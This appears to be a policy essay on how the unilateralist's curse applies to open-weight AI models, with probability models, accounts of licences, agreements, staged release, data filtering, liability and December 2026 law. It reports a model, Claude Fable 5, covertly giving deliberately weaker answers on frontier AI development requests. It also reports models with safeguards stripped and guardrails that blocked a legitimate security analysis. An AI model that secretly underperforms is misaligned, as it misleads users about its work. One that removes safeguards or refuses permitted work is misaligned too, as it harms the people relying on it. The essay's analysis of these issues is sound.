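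The delays are short. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues found, that length grows by about 30% in six weeks and 9% in 14 days. A company that stops for that long gives up a modest lead, and the time gained is also modest. Amodei doesn't claim that such delays would do more. He calls stopping or pausing AI development altogether "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

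#### Why would a rival follow?

Amodei thinks competition spreads good practices, and calls this a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few of these conversations, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

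Reputation can penalise careless behaviour without a regulator, but this relies on there being few companies. They compete for the same engineers, so a bad reputation makes it harder to hire. That penalty doesn't affect someone running a downloaded model at home, because they aren't recruiting.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the mechanism exists but doubts that its benefits outweigh its harms. He argues that by staying ahead, Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and he considers even Anthropic's standards far too low. He also worries that applicants may praise a practice mainly to seem a good fit for the company, which would mislead rivals about how much engineers care about it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf questions more broadly whether the industry should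 police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for everyone to slow down.

Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay, Nolan reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026), but one day's trading is little evidence of what a longer pause would cost.

Even with so few companies, outsiders also have trouble detecting a breach, because they can't see whether a lab has started a training run. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who get access similar to an employee's, and Amodei wants other companies to do the same. This could work for a dozen companies, but evaluators couldn't be placed in thousands of private homes and offices.

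#### Agreements among companies

On September 29, 2026, Donald Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, independent audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legally binding rules. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But even a voluntary promise gives officials something to hold a company to. When the cryptographic weaknesses became known, the director of national intelligence publicly reminded the companies of their commitments under the accord.

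Six countries and ten companies signed the November 9 Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, The Next Web reports. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Shared alerts could help signatories notice a danger sooner, but the unilateralist's curse depends on whoever is most willing to act, and that may well be a non-signatory.

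All these promises come from organisations that are easy to find and have something to lose. They mostly cover how the companies train and run their own models, and none of them binds a person who has downloaded someone else's model.

### What restrains people who download models?

Many people who hold these models have made no promise about how they will use them. When DeepSeek published its V3 model in December 2024, the licence banned military use and several kinds of harmful use. R1, released a month later, came with the MIT licence, a standard software licence with no such bans. Permissive licences like this are now common among the leading open models. A norm of obeying existing rules can't do much when the licence has no rule about the step a holder is considering, although criminal law still applies.

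Stricter terms have not held well either. In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model only to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. Almost everyone with access kept to the terms, yet about a week later somebody posted the weights on the forum 4chan. Meta sent takedown notices, but copies kept circulating.

Licence terms also get lost as people build on each other's work. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced the licences of 1.6 million models into 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of cases where developers built a model into an application, they replaced restrictive terms with a permissive licence. Most of this is probably carelessness, and it isn't evidence of dangerous use, but later users may never see the original developer's conditions.

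#### Platforms and peers

Websites that host models can do more than licences because they can remove files. The best-known test came in June 2022, when Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, trained a model on years of posts from one of 4chan's most abusive boards. He used it to run bots that posted thousands of messages on the board, and he shared the model on Hugging Face. Hugging Face first restricted access to the model and then disabled downloads. Hundreds of researchers signed a letter condemning what he had done.

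The community reacted quickly, and the letter probably made other researchers less keen to try something similar. But people had already downloaded the model, and copies remained available elsewhere. The reaction also depended on Kilcher using his own name, because an anonymous poster would have had no reputation to lose.

Many of the people best able to make a dangerous discovery work under their own names at universities or companies and want their colleagues' respect. The larger AI conferences also ask reviewers to flag ethical problems in papers. These researchers' situation is closer to the microbiologists' in 1974 than one would expect from the figure of 5,000. Norms influence them most when they need a conference to publish their work, and less when they can post a paper online themselves.

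#### Models without safeguards

People have published thousands of variants of open-weight models with the safeguards removed, and these variants are the most direct evidence of how open-weight users treat a safety norm. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), Sokhansanj studied about 8,600 repositories of such models and tested 20 of the models on unsafe requests. These 20 complied with 80% of the requests on average, compared with 19% for unmodified models.

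These repositories make up well under 1% of the models on Hugging Face, so by this measure nearly everyone who publishes a model leaves the safeguards alone or has no reason to touch them. Some people remove them without bad intentions, for example to study security, write violent fiction or stop a model from refusing harmless questions.

But once someone removes a model's safeguards and uploads the result, anyone can download it, even without the skill to make it. Sokhansanj also found that the 20 largest providers accounted for nearly 86% of downloads. A platform could therefore make these models much harder to find by acting against a few accounts, but it couldn't recall existing copies or stop someone from uploading them elsewhere.

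### How much do well-behaved users help?

Good behaviour by most users clearly helps with harm that adds up, such as the damage from unattended AI agents.

When one holder can take a step alone, the chance that somebody takes it depends roughly on only the holders who ignore the norm, as in the earlier example of ten naive holders. Suppose there are 5,000 holders, with independent, normally distributed errors, and the step's true value is −3. The chance that somebody takes it is 6.5% if 1% of holders ignore the norm, and 49% if 10% do.

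Those figures are probably too optimistic, because they assume that the people who ignore the norm are a random sample. Without any norm, only about seven of the 5,000 would take a step whose true value is −3. The rest would hold back anyway, so their compliance makes no difference. The norm helps only if it restrains those seven, who have badly overestimated the step's value and may see no reason for caution.

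A modest norm could restrain people like these if they are sincere. Each holder would ask one well-informed colleague before acting, and go ahead only if the colleague agreed. If the colleagues' errors were independent too, the chance that somebody takes a step with a true value of −3 would fall to about 0.9%, although at −2 it would still be 92%. Holders would need to pick a colleague who doesn't already share their view and accept a refusal without asking someone else, but they wouldn't need to know who the other 4,999 holders were.

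## When is it good that one actor can go ahead alone?

A model holder who drops an idea because a colleague says no will sometimes give up a good one. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that losing good ideas this way is a bigger problem than the harm from people acting alone, because in most areas acting alone has done far more good than harm.

The post's examples include Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery in the American South, and Oskar Schindler, who saved about 1,200 Jews from the Nazis. Ignaz Semmelweis made doctors wash their hands before delivering babies, although many colleagues rejected his reasons. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, decided in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm.

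People also have plenty of reasons to conform already. They tend to go along with a group, they are loyal to their friends, and dissenters risk anything from lost funding to execution. Better ideas are already hard to find. According to the post, a general rule against acting alone would slow progress everywhere to prevent harm in a few areas, such as weapons technology, where people already understand the danger. Anyone who wants a person to hold back should therefore point to a specific harm.

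### What history can show

Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is "not at all clear" that following their principle of conformity in the past would have made things better. Mavericks and dissidents often began what people now regard as progress, while institutions tried to stop them.

Their main example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of the Vietnam War, in 1971. Most people with access to the study presumably thought leaking it would do more harm than good. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among those people and followed the result, he would have kept quiet.

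One reply in "The Unilateralist's Curse" is that people may remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures, perhaps because the successes were rarer but more extreme. This only partly answers the objection, since a few enormous successes could outweigh many small failures. But history can't include a mistake that ended civilisation, because nobody would be left to record it.

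They also suggest that Ellsberg could have imagined a vote that included the public, which might have supported him. That makes the principle less rigid, but also easier to abuse. A model holder who wants to publish a dangerous method can also imagine that the public would support them, and nobody can check by asking the public without revealing the method.

Their last reply is that the curse may have done good by accident. If scholars of past centuries were far too obedient, a tendency to act alone too often would have brought them closer to the right amount of independence. But science has rewarded originality since the Enlightenment, so the old bias against acting alone may be weak or gone. AI research also rewards originality, because people compete to publish first. In the games run by Lewis and colleagues, people usually acted alone too often, although the players faced none of the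 punishments that real dissenters do. Excessive deference is more likely inside an AI company, where an employee who reveals a danger can lose their job.

One commenter on the LessWrong post objects that the famous examples mostly involve people with different aims. The Church did not share Galileo's view of what was good, and many of the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed. Tubman and Schindler were likewise defying slaveholders and Nazis, not well-meaning colleagues who judged the action differently. Semmelweis is a better test because the other doctors also wanted their patients to live. But a hospital could try handwashing on one ward and stop if it didn't work. Petrov's case supports letting one person refuse to act, rather than letting one person go ahead alone.

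Arguing from specific harms works when somebody can name the harm. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb didn't know about the harm, so they couldn't have named it. The harms of new AI methods may often be unknown in the same way. Still, the post is right that a rule applied to everything would have serious drawbacks. Armstrong would probably agree, since he wanted special caution only where other safeguards are missing.

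Another commenter points out that pressure to conform can also damage the group's judgement. Agreement among people who think independently is strong evidence, but if doubters keep quiet or copy a respected figure, the group's agreement is much weaker evidence. The commenter advises people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which is close to Bostrom and colleagues' slogan.

### When anyone can block a good step

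When each member of a group can veto an action, as the permanent members of the UN Security Council can, the most pessimistic member decides, so a larger group is more likely to miss something good. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this mirror image of the curse with a Norse myth. The goddess of the underworld agreed to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world wept for him. Everything did except one giantess, so Baldr stayed dead.

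The calculation is the same as before, but with the sign reversed. The next table assumes that errors are independent and normally distributed, and that each member consents whenever their own estimate is positive.

| True value of the step | Chance that at least one of 5 blocks it | Chance that at least one of 128 blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 58% | over 99.9% |
| +2 | 11% | 95% |
| +3 | 0.7% | 16% |

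The larger group matches the 128 countries in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they ended a conference in Geneva in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and will keep talking until 2028. The conference decides by consensus. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, despite broad support for new rules, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The countries agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose legal status they left open. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) also attributes the outcome to American opposition.

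Russia and the United States may have been protecting their own military plans rather than misjudging what was best for everyone. Interests like these make consensus even harder to reach than the table suggests, because a country can block a rule that it knows would be good for the world.

Rules for AI developers have the same problem. In Anthropic's reply to the July 2026 open letter on open-weight models, Amodei calls for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models. He says testing would only be effective if it were global, so even the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part. He thinks limited cooperation may be possible on biological weapons, since preventing them is in China's interest too. If a rule worth +1 needed the consent of a dozen developers, at least one would block it 87% of the time.

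Requiring unanimous consent can therefore be very useful or very harmful, depending on what needs the consent. Harmful releases would be rare if all twelve developers had to agree before any of them published a dangerous model, but that rule will probably never exist if all twelve must first agree to adopt it.

#### Research that needs permission

Researchers who use closed models need a company's permission, and the company can refuse work that would have made AI safer. For example, the documentation for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, disclosed that the model would give weaker answers, without telling users, to requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that critics, including some safety experts who usually side with Anthropic,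 called this "secret sabotage". Within about a day the company apologised and said it would make the limits visible, though it did not remove them.

Anthropic had estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It defended them as a way to avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms" (its ban on using Claude to develop competing models). The limits weren't aimed at safety research, but they could affect it because much of it involves training models. A hidden limit can also do more damage than a refusal, because a researcher who gets a deliberately weak answer may conclude that the idea doesn't work instead of going elsewhere.

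One company usually can't block research by refusing to do it, because another company can go ahead alone. If five companies independently judged a project that is worth +1, all five would refuse it only about 0.01% of the time. If they all used the same criteria, they would refuse it 16% of the time. Shared criteria seem to be a problem for security work. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the guardrails of commercial models blocked the company's analysis of a break-in, so its staff ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2. The company adds that this is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

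### Ninety-nine good steps and one bad one

More holders make it more likely that somebody takes a good step, but the gain is small if everyone is already considering that step. With five naive holders, at least one would almost always take a step worth +1, so adding another 4,995 would barely raise the chance.

Additional holders make much more difference when the step requires an unusual idea. Suppose only one holder in a thousand would think of a particular experiment, and its true value is +1. The chance that somebody thinks of it and goes ahead is 0.4% with five holders and 98.5% with 5,000. For an equally unusual step worth −1, the chance rises from 0.08% to 55%. The larger group takes more good steps and more bad ones, so whether it does good overall depends on how many of the possible steps are good and how bad the worst ones are.

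Economists have studied the same choice inside organisations. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, compared a pair of reviewers who can each approve a project alone with a pair who must both approve it. The first pair accepts more bad projects, and the second rejects more good ones. The two systems differ only when the reviewers disagree. Letting either reviewer approve is therefore better if the disputed projects are worth having on average:

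a × G × p(1 − p) > (1 − a) × L × q(1 − q)

Here a is the share of projects that are good, G is the gain from a good one, and L is the loss from a bad one. A reviewer approves a good project with probability p and a bad one with probability q.

Suppose that of 100 possible steps, 99 would each do one unit of good and one would do L units of harm. Each person judges any step correctly 75% of the time. Under the formula, either of two people should be free to go ahead alone if L is less than 99, and both should have to agree if L is greater.

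With larger groups, the average total value of the 100 decisions is:

| Who decides | Loss of 10 | Loss of 50 | Loss of 200 | Loss of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of 5,000 can go ahead | 89 | 49 | −101 | −9,901 |
| One person, chosen in advance | 72 | 62 | 24 | −2,426 |
| Majority of fifteen | 97 | 96 | 94 | −76 |
| All of five must agree | 23 | 23 | 23 | 14 |
| All of 5,000 must agree | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

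If the bad step causes a loss of 10, letting anyone go ahead works well, and much better than requiring everyone's agreement. If the loss is above 33, it would be better to let one person decide everything, and if it is above 99, it would be better if nobody ever did anything. The share of good steps is 99% in every column, so even if most of what people do with open models is good, that isn't enough to tell us which rule is best.

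A majority vote does best in the first three columns, but it isn't always available. When the loss is 10,000, even a 1.7% chance of approving the bad step is too high, and only the rule that all five must agree still produces a gain on average.

The example is unfair to wide access in one respect, because it assumes that a catastrophic step is as hard to recognise as a mildly bad one. If only one holder in 500,000 would mistake it for a good step, there would be a 1% chance that any of the 5,000 took it, and free action would still be worth 97 units at a loss of 200. But this requires holders to be very reliable. If one in a thousand made the mistake, somebody would almost certainly take the step.

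A commenter on the LessWrong post observes that if the inventor of the machine gun had held back, somebody else would have invented it slightly later. Much the same is true of many good inventions, so blocking one often just delays it. In medicine, many people can still die because of such a delay. But an irreversible loss also prevents every good step that would have come afterwards.

### The July 2026 open letter

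Companies that want wide access argued for it in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter published on July 24. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Trump administration was then considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models, after the release of Kimi K3.

The signatories argue that businesses, universities and public institutions can use open-weight models without training their own or depending on one supplier, and that the resulting competition lowers prices and spreads the gains. They accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability that they can run and adapt. They also think relying on a few closed models is dangerous, because each is a single point of failure whose flaws outsiders may be unable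 to see.

Amodei agrees with much of what the signatories say about access and competition. He disputes that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. The Hugging Face break-in supports the signatories' view on cybersecurity, but it provides little evidence about biology, where Amodei expects attackers to move much faster than defenders.

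#### Who signed, and why?

Twenty-five companies and organisations signed the first version, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, and the list later grew to more than 250, including Amazon.

Many signatories would profit from what they recommend. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Nvidia benefits from every additional model that needs its chips. 吕's *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (2026) adds that Nvidia plans to spend $26 billion on open-weight models over five years. 吕 writes that Microsoft wants to avoid depending on one closed supplier, even though it is OpenAI's largest shareholder, and that Meta can use free models to undercut rivals that charge for theirs. Investment firms back start-ups that can't afford to train a large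 model. Replit, which sells a tool for building software, told Forlini that it would welcome the pressure on prices.

Anthropic has the opposite interest, because it sells access to closed models. But companies' interests don't always predict their positions. 吕 said OpenAI was absent from the first list because it needed to protect its closed business before selling shares to the public, yet OpenAI signed the same weekend. Forlini suspects that OpenAI signed to discourage the government from deciding which models companies may offer.

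This makes the number of signatures weak evidence for the letter's arguments, but it doesn't make the arguments wrong. A company that earns money from each release and bears little of the harm from misuse has good reason to accept more risk than the public would.

### The danger of a few gatekeepers

Some researchers object to closed models mainly because they concentrate power, rather than because of their prices. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) takes the danger of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously, but warns of a "permissioned frontier" where a handful of companies decide who can do advanced research. Konwinski co-founded the software company Databricks, which signed the letter.

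Konwinski thinks Anthropic's mistake with Fable 5 was to assume that the decision was its to make. The people running the leading labs may be thoughtful, but "good intentions are not a governance system". Medicine and aviation became safer because many people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes. If only employees of a few secretive labs can study the most capable models, fewer people will notice what those labs have missed.

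Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, made a sharper version of the complaint Goldman refers to. Howard argued that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier AI research while limiting everyone else's use, so the frontier would keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to reduce the number of holders. Five labs make fewer independent judgements than 5,000 holders, but when one of the five makes a mistake, there may be nobody outside the labs strong enough to notice or resist it. The basic model of the curse leaves this out because it assumes that a step has the same value whoever takes it.

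Publishing weights is only a partial remedy. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted in an early review that open models can reduce dependence on a few rich companies, but that many users lack the computing power and data to use them fully. James Landay, a computer scientist quoted by Stanford HAI, distinguishes being able to run a model from being able to trust and improve it. Trusting and improving a model usually requires its training data and code, which most developers keep private. Konwinski rejects "openness at all costs" and wants a publicly and privately funded research commons with its own large computers.

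*Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the choice over open-weight AI as one between "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs". It predicts that open-weight AI will prove unsustainable in the long run, but opposes spending political effort on a ban now. It argues that governments rarely prepare for a disaster but usually react strongly after the first one, so early action is needed only where waiting for a first, smaller disaster would be too late. It predicts that AI-enabled hacking would cost billions of dollars and then bring a crackdown. It argues that bioterrorism should also give some warning, because AI would make attacks twice as deadly before it made them a thousand times as deadly.

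The essay acknowledges that such attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that the large disaster might come before the small one. A ban after the first disaster would also leave the old weights in circulation. The essay argues that open-weight models are less worrying because people can use them but not improve on them, so a copy doesn't turn its holder into a frontier lab. That assumption is weaker for models that can do AI research, at least when their holders have enough computing power.

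We should count the harm from concentrating power as well as the harm from a harmful step. In the earlier example with a loss of 50, letting one person decide is better than letting 5,000 people act freely by about 13 units. If giving one person that power did more than 13 units of damage in other ways, free action would be better. With a loss of 200, the damage would have to exceed 125 units. Nobody has a reliable estimate of either harm for AI, but there are options between one decider and 5,000. For example, a research commons could let many more people study the strongest models without giving each of them a copy.

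## Which measures work without every holder's consent?

Besides a research commons, several measures don't require persuading thousands of strangers. Each changes one factor behind the curse: how many people can take a step, what one copy of a model can do, what a holder stands to lose by acting, or how much harm the step does.

### Fewer people able to take the step

Suppose a step has a true value of −3 and 5,000 holders could take it. Each takes it if they estimate its value to be positive, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each holder then has a 99.865% chance of holding back, and the chance that at least one acts is 99.9%. If a measure leaves only 50 people able to take the step, that chance falls to about 6.5% (1 − 0.99865^50).

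| People still able to act | Chance at −2 | Chance at −3 | Chance at −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 15% |
| 2,500 | over 99.9% | 97% | 8% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 49% | 1.6% |
| 50 | 68% | 6.5% | 0.16% |

At −3, halving the group barely lowers the chance that someone acts, and removing nine people in ten still leaves that chance at about 50%. Leaks matter for the same reason. If a tenth of the 4,950 excluded people find a way round the measure, 545 people can still act, and the chance that at least one does is 52%.

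The 6.5% also depends on errors being normally distributed. With the fat-tailed errors that Bailey found in scientific measurements (Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom), 50 people have a 29% chance of taking the step. If errors are normal but people also differ in risk tolerance, as in the threshold model, the chance is 57%.

The measure mostly burdens legitimate users. Only about seven of the 5,000 would have taken the harmful step, so it shuts out roughly 740 harmless people for each one it stops. It also prevents good work. In the earlier example of an unusual experiment worth +1, which only one holder in a thousand would think of, the chance that somebody runs it falls from 98.5% to 4%. The measure prevents about 2.8 units of expected harm, and losing three such experiments would cancel that out. A measure that blocks only the dangerous step avoids these burdens, but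 most available measures restrict the model or the hardware.

#### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer offers a model through its own service or to chosen partners, watches what happens, and publishes the weights later if nothing goes wrong. *Beyond the Binary* proposes that a developer publish the weights only when there is credible evidence that it can manage the risks. Government AI safety institutes would set the thresholds and the test methods.

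In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages, publishing four sizes between February and November. In August two researchers at Brown University trained and published their own version of the largest size, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. GPT-2 proved fairly harmless, but the episode shows that one developer can't delay access to a model's capabilities if another publishes an equivalent model sooner.

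Staged release inconveniences users little if the wait is short, although people without a well-known employer may find it hard to qualify as partners. It gives developers time and some evidence about misuse. The trial can't show what people will do with the weights once they can retrain them, and staging works poorly when developers are nearly tied, because a rival may publish a similar model before the trial ends.

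#### Checks by computing providers

Companies that rent out large amounts of computing power could check who their customers are and report unusually large jobs, much as banks report large transactions. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for training runs. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those who train large models. The department had not adopted the rule by January 2025, when, according to *Beyond the Binary*, President Trump rescinded Biden's order.

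A threshold that high misses most of what holders do. A thousand H100 chips running for a month perform about 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold. The eighteen chips needed to load Kimi K3 would fall far short of it. Lowering the threshold would catch more research runs, but many ordinary companies and universities would be reported too.

These checks suit the few dozen organisations that could train a strong new model. They don't cover people who own their hardware or people who post dangerous findings.

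Rules based on identity can also be very disruptive. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The order did stop access, but no developer could have disabled models whose weights were already published.

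### Copies that can do less

A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. The evidence for this safeguard is stronger than for any other that stays with the weights.

For *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove text relevant to biological weapons. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing required and did no measurable damage to unrelated abilities. When the researchers tried to put the knowledge back, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood.

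Rathi and Radford reported a related result in January 2026, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered models were about as good at medicine as unfiltered models trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power, and the effect was larger in larger models. This is encouraging, although even the largest of these models were tiny compared with Kimi K3.

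Attempts to remove knowledge after training have done much worse. Che and colleagues found in 2025 that as few as sixteen steps of further training could undo the leading methods. Some developers also train models to resist later modification, but researchers have repeatedly found that these defences fail when someone changes the retraining method.

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous information when someone gave it to them, such as through a search tool. Filtering therefore hinders a holder who already has the right documents less than one who starts with nothing. In the formula, filtering mainly lowers the number of people able to act, because it removes those who needed the model's expertise.

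Filtering training data helps least with AI research itself. Biological weapons are a narrow subject that most users never ask about, but a model that had learned nothing about training neural networks or running experiments would be a poor programmer and scientist. A strong general model could also probably catch up by reading the missing papers. So filtering can keep certain dangerous knowledge out of a research-capable model at release, but it can't easily prevent a model from being able to do AI research.

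Most people would lose little from filtering. It would most affect vaccine researchers and others who study dangerous pathogens, who would need a closed model or supervised access to an unfiltered one.

### Making harm expensive

Liability raises the expected benefit a holder requires before acting. Suppose the prospect of being sued raises it by one unit for every holder. The chance that at least one of 5,000 holders takes a step with a value of −3 then falls from 99.9% to 15%, which is the chance for a step at −4 without liability. If the courts can't reach a tenth of the holders, because they are anonymous, abroad or penniless, the chance falls only to 56%.

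Even holders whom courts can reach may owe far more than they have. Suppose an action would do $1 billion of damage, and the person considering it has $100,000 and a 50% chance of being identified. Their expected loss is at most $50,000, or one twenty-thousandth of the harm.

Developers are easier to find than holders and usually have more money, so liability suits the decision to publish a model better than the decisions holders make afterward. But it is hard to say how much a developer should be liable for once a stranger has retrained its model. If developers had to pay for all the harm holders caused, universities and small companies would probably stop publishing before large companies did. Without any liability, developers would have little financial reason to consider what the most reckless holder might do. A compromise would make them pay for harm that reasonable testing before release,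 including attempts to retrain the model, would have revealed.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products sold after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. A hobbyist who posts a modified model would probably be exempt, but a company that publishes weights to win customers might not be.

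A US House Democrat has circulated a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) instead proposes a safe harbour for open weights, which would protect people from legal penalties if they met set conditions. Its effect on risk would depend on how strict those conditions were.

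Compulsory insurance could give someone with expertise a reason to check a release in advance. American nuclear operators, for example, must carry $500 million of private cover for each large site. But insurers set prices from past claims, and a new kind of catastrophe has none. If a reactor becomes too risky, its insurer can decline to renew cover and the operator can then shut it down, but nobody can shut down published weights, which would remain a risk long after any annual policy had expired.

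### Making the same step less harmful

Defenders can prepare without knowing who the holders are. For cyberattacks, they have some time because the leading open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the gap was four to seven months, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). If developers let defenders use a closed model during those months, defenders can look for flaws before attackers can find them.

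AI systems could already find and fix software flaws in 2025. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and fixed 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. A draft House bill would require AI companies to give open-source software developers access to advanced models for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Cybersecurity Dive notes that these developers have struggled with a flood of AI-generated bug reports, so the access would be most useful for writing and checking repairs. Someone would still have to persuade hospitals, factories and local governments to install the repairs.

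Biology offers a good example of telling defenders first. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen for dangerous sequences. In 2023, researchers led by Microsoft discovered that AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins could sometimes get past it. They warned the companies and helped improve the software before publishing their study in October 2025. The updated software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The software protects only against people who order from a company that screens, but it places very little burden on legitimate customers.

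#### When a partial defence backfires

In the basic formula, making a step less harmful also makes people more willing to take it. Suppose defenders reduce a harm from −3 to −1, and the holders know this. With 5,000 holders, somebody will almost certainly act either way, so the expected loss falls from 3 units to 1. With five holders, the chance that somebody acts rises from 0.7% to 58%, so the expected loss rises from 0.02 to 0.58.

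A partial defence can increase the expected loss even in a large group. If defenders halve a harm from −4 to −2, the expected loss with 5,000 holders rises from about 0.6 to 2, because someone is more likely to act. Partial defences are therefore most useful when somebody is almost certain to act already, or when the danger comes from people who want to do harm, since a better defence won't make them more likely to act. A defence that removes nearly all the harm is worth having in any case.

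### The law in December 2026

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to developers who offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. Developers who publish their weights under a free and open licence are exempt from some of the paperwork, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. Developers of models that pose such a risk, open or closed, must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

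Under the EU AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Efficient models can fall below this threshold. DeepSeek's published figures for V3, released in December 2024, imply about 3 × 10^24 operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its abilities or reach.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand information, evaluate models, restrict or recall them, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Recalling an open-weight model could remove it from the main websites and stop European companies from offering it, but couldn't delete private copies. For that reason, according to *Beyond the Binary*, the EU's code of practice asks open-weight developers to concentrate on safeguards before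 release and on warning the model's users.

Few holders have duties of their own as model providers. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that.

#### The United States

The best-known American government study of the question is out of date. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, recommended monitoring open-weight models without restricting them. The NTIA was assessing models that could do very little AI research, and it wrote the report under an executive order that Trump later rescinded.

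No federal law in force specifically governs publishing model weights. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The federal government has a voluntary framework for frontier models, which it finished in August 2026 but did not publish. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is not voluntary in practice.

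Members of Congress have put forward three serious proposals. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place. The table follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Proposal | Who tests the models | What else it would do |
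|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Sets binding standards, makes developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

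All three are aimed at developers. Since publishing weights is one way of releasing a model, the power to block a release should cover an American company that wants to publish a dangerous model's weights. That would reduce the number of developers able to decide alone to publish such a model. It would not affect weights that are already public, and an order to halt a model would stop only the copies that its developer or a hosting service runs.

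A law's effect also depends on which developers it covers. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, since revised, set its coverage by computing power, revenue and spending, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). A co-sponsor, quoted by the Office of Rep. Obernolte, said it would apply to only a "handful of companies". Thresholds like these exempt start-ups and universities, but a small company that found a much cheaper way to train models could publish a strong one without reaching them.

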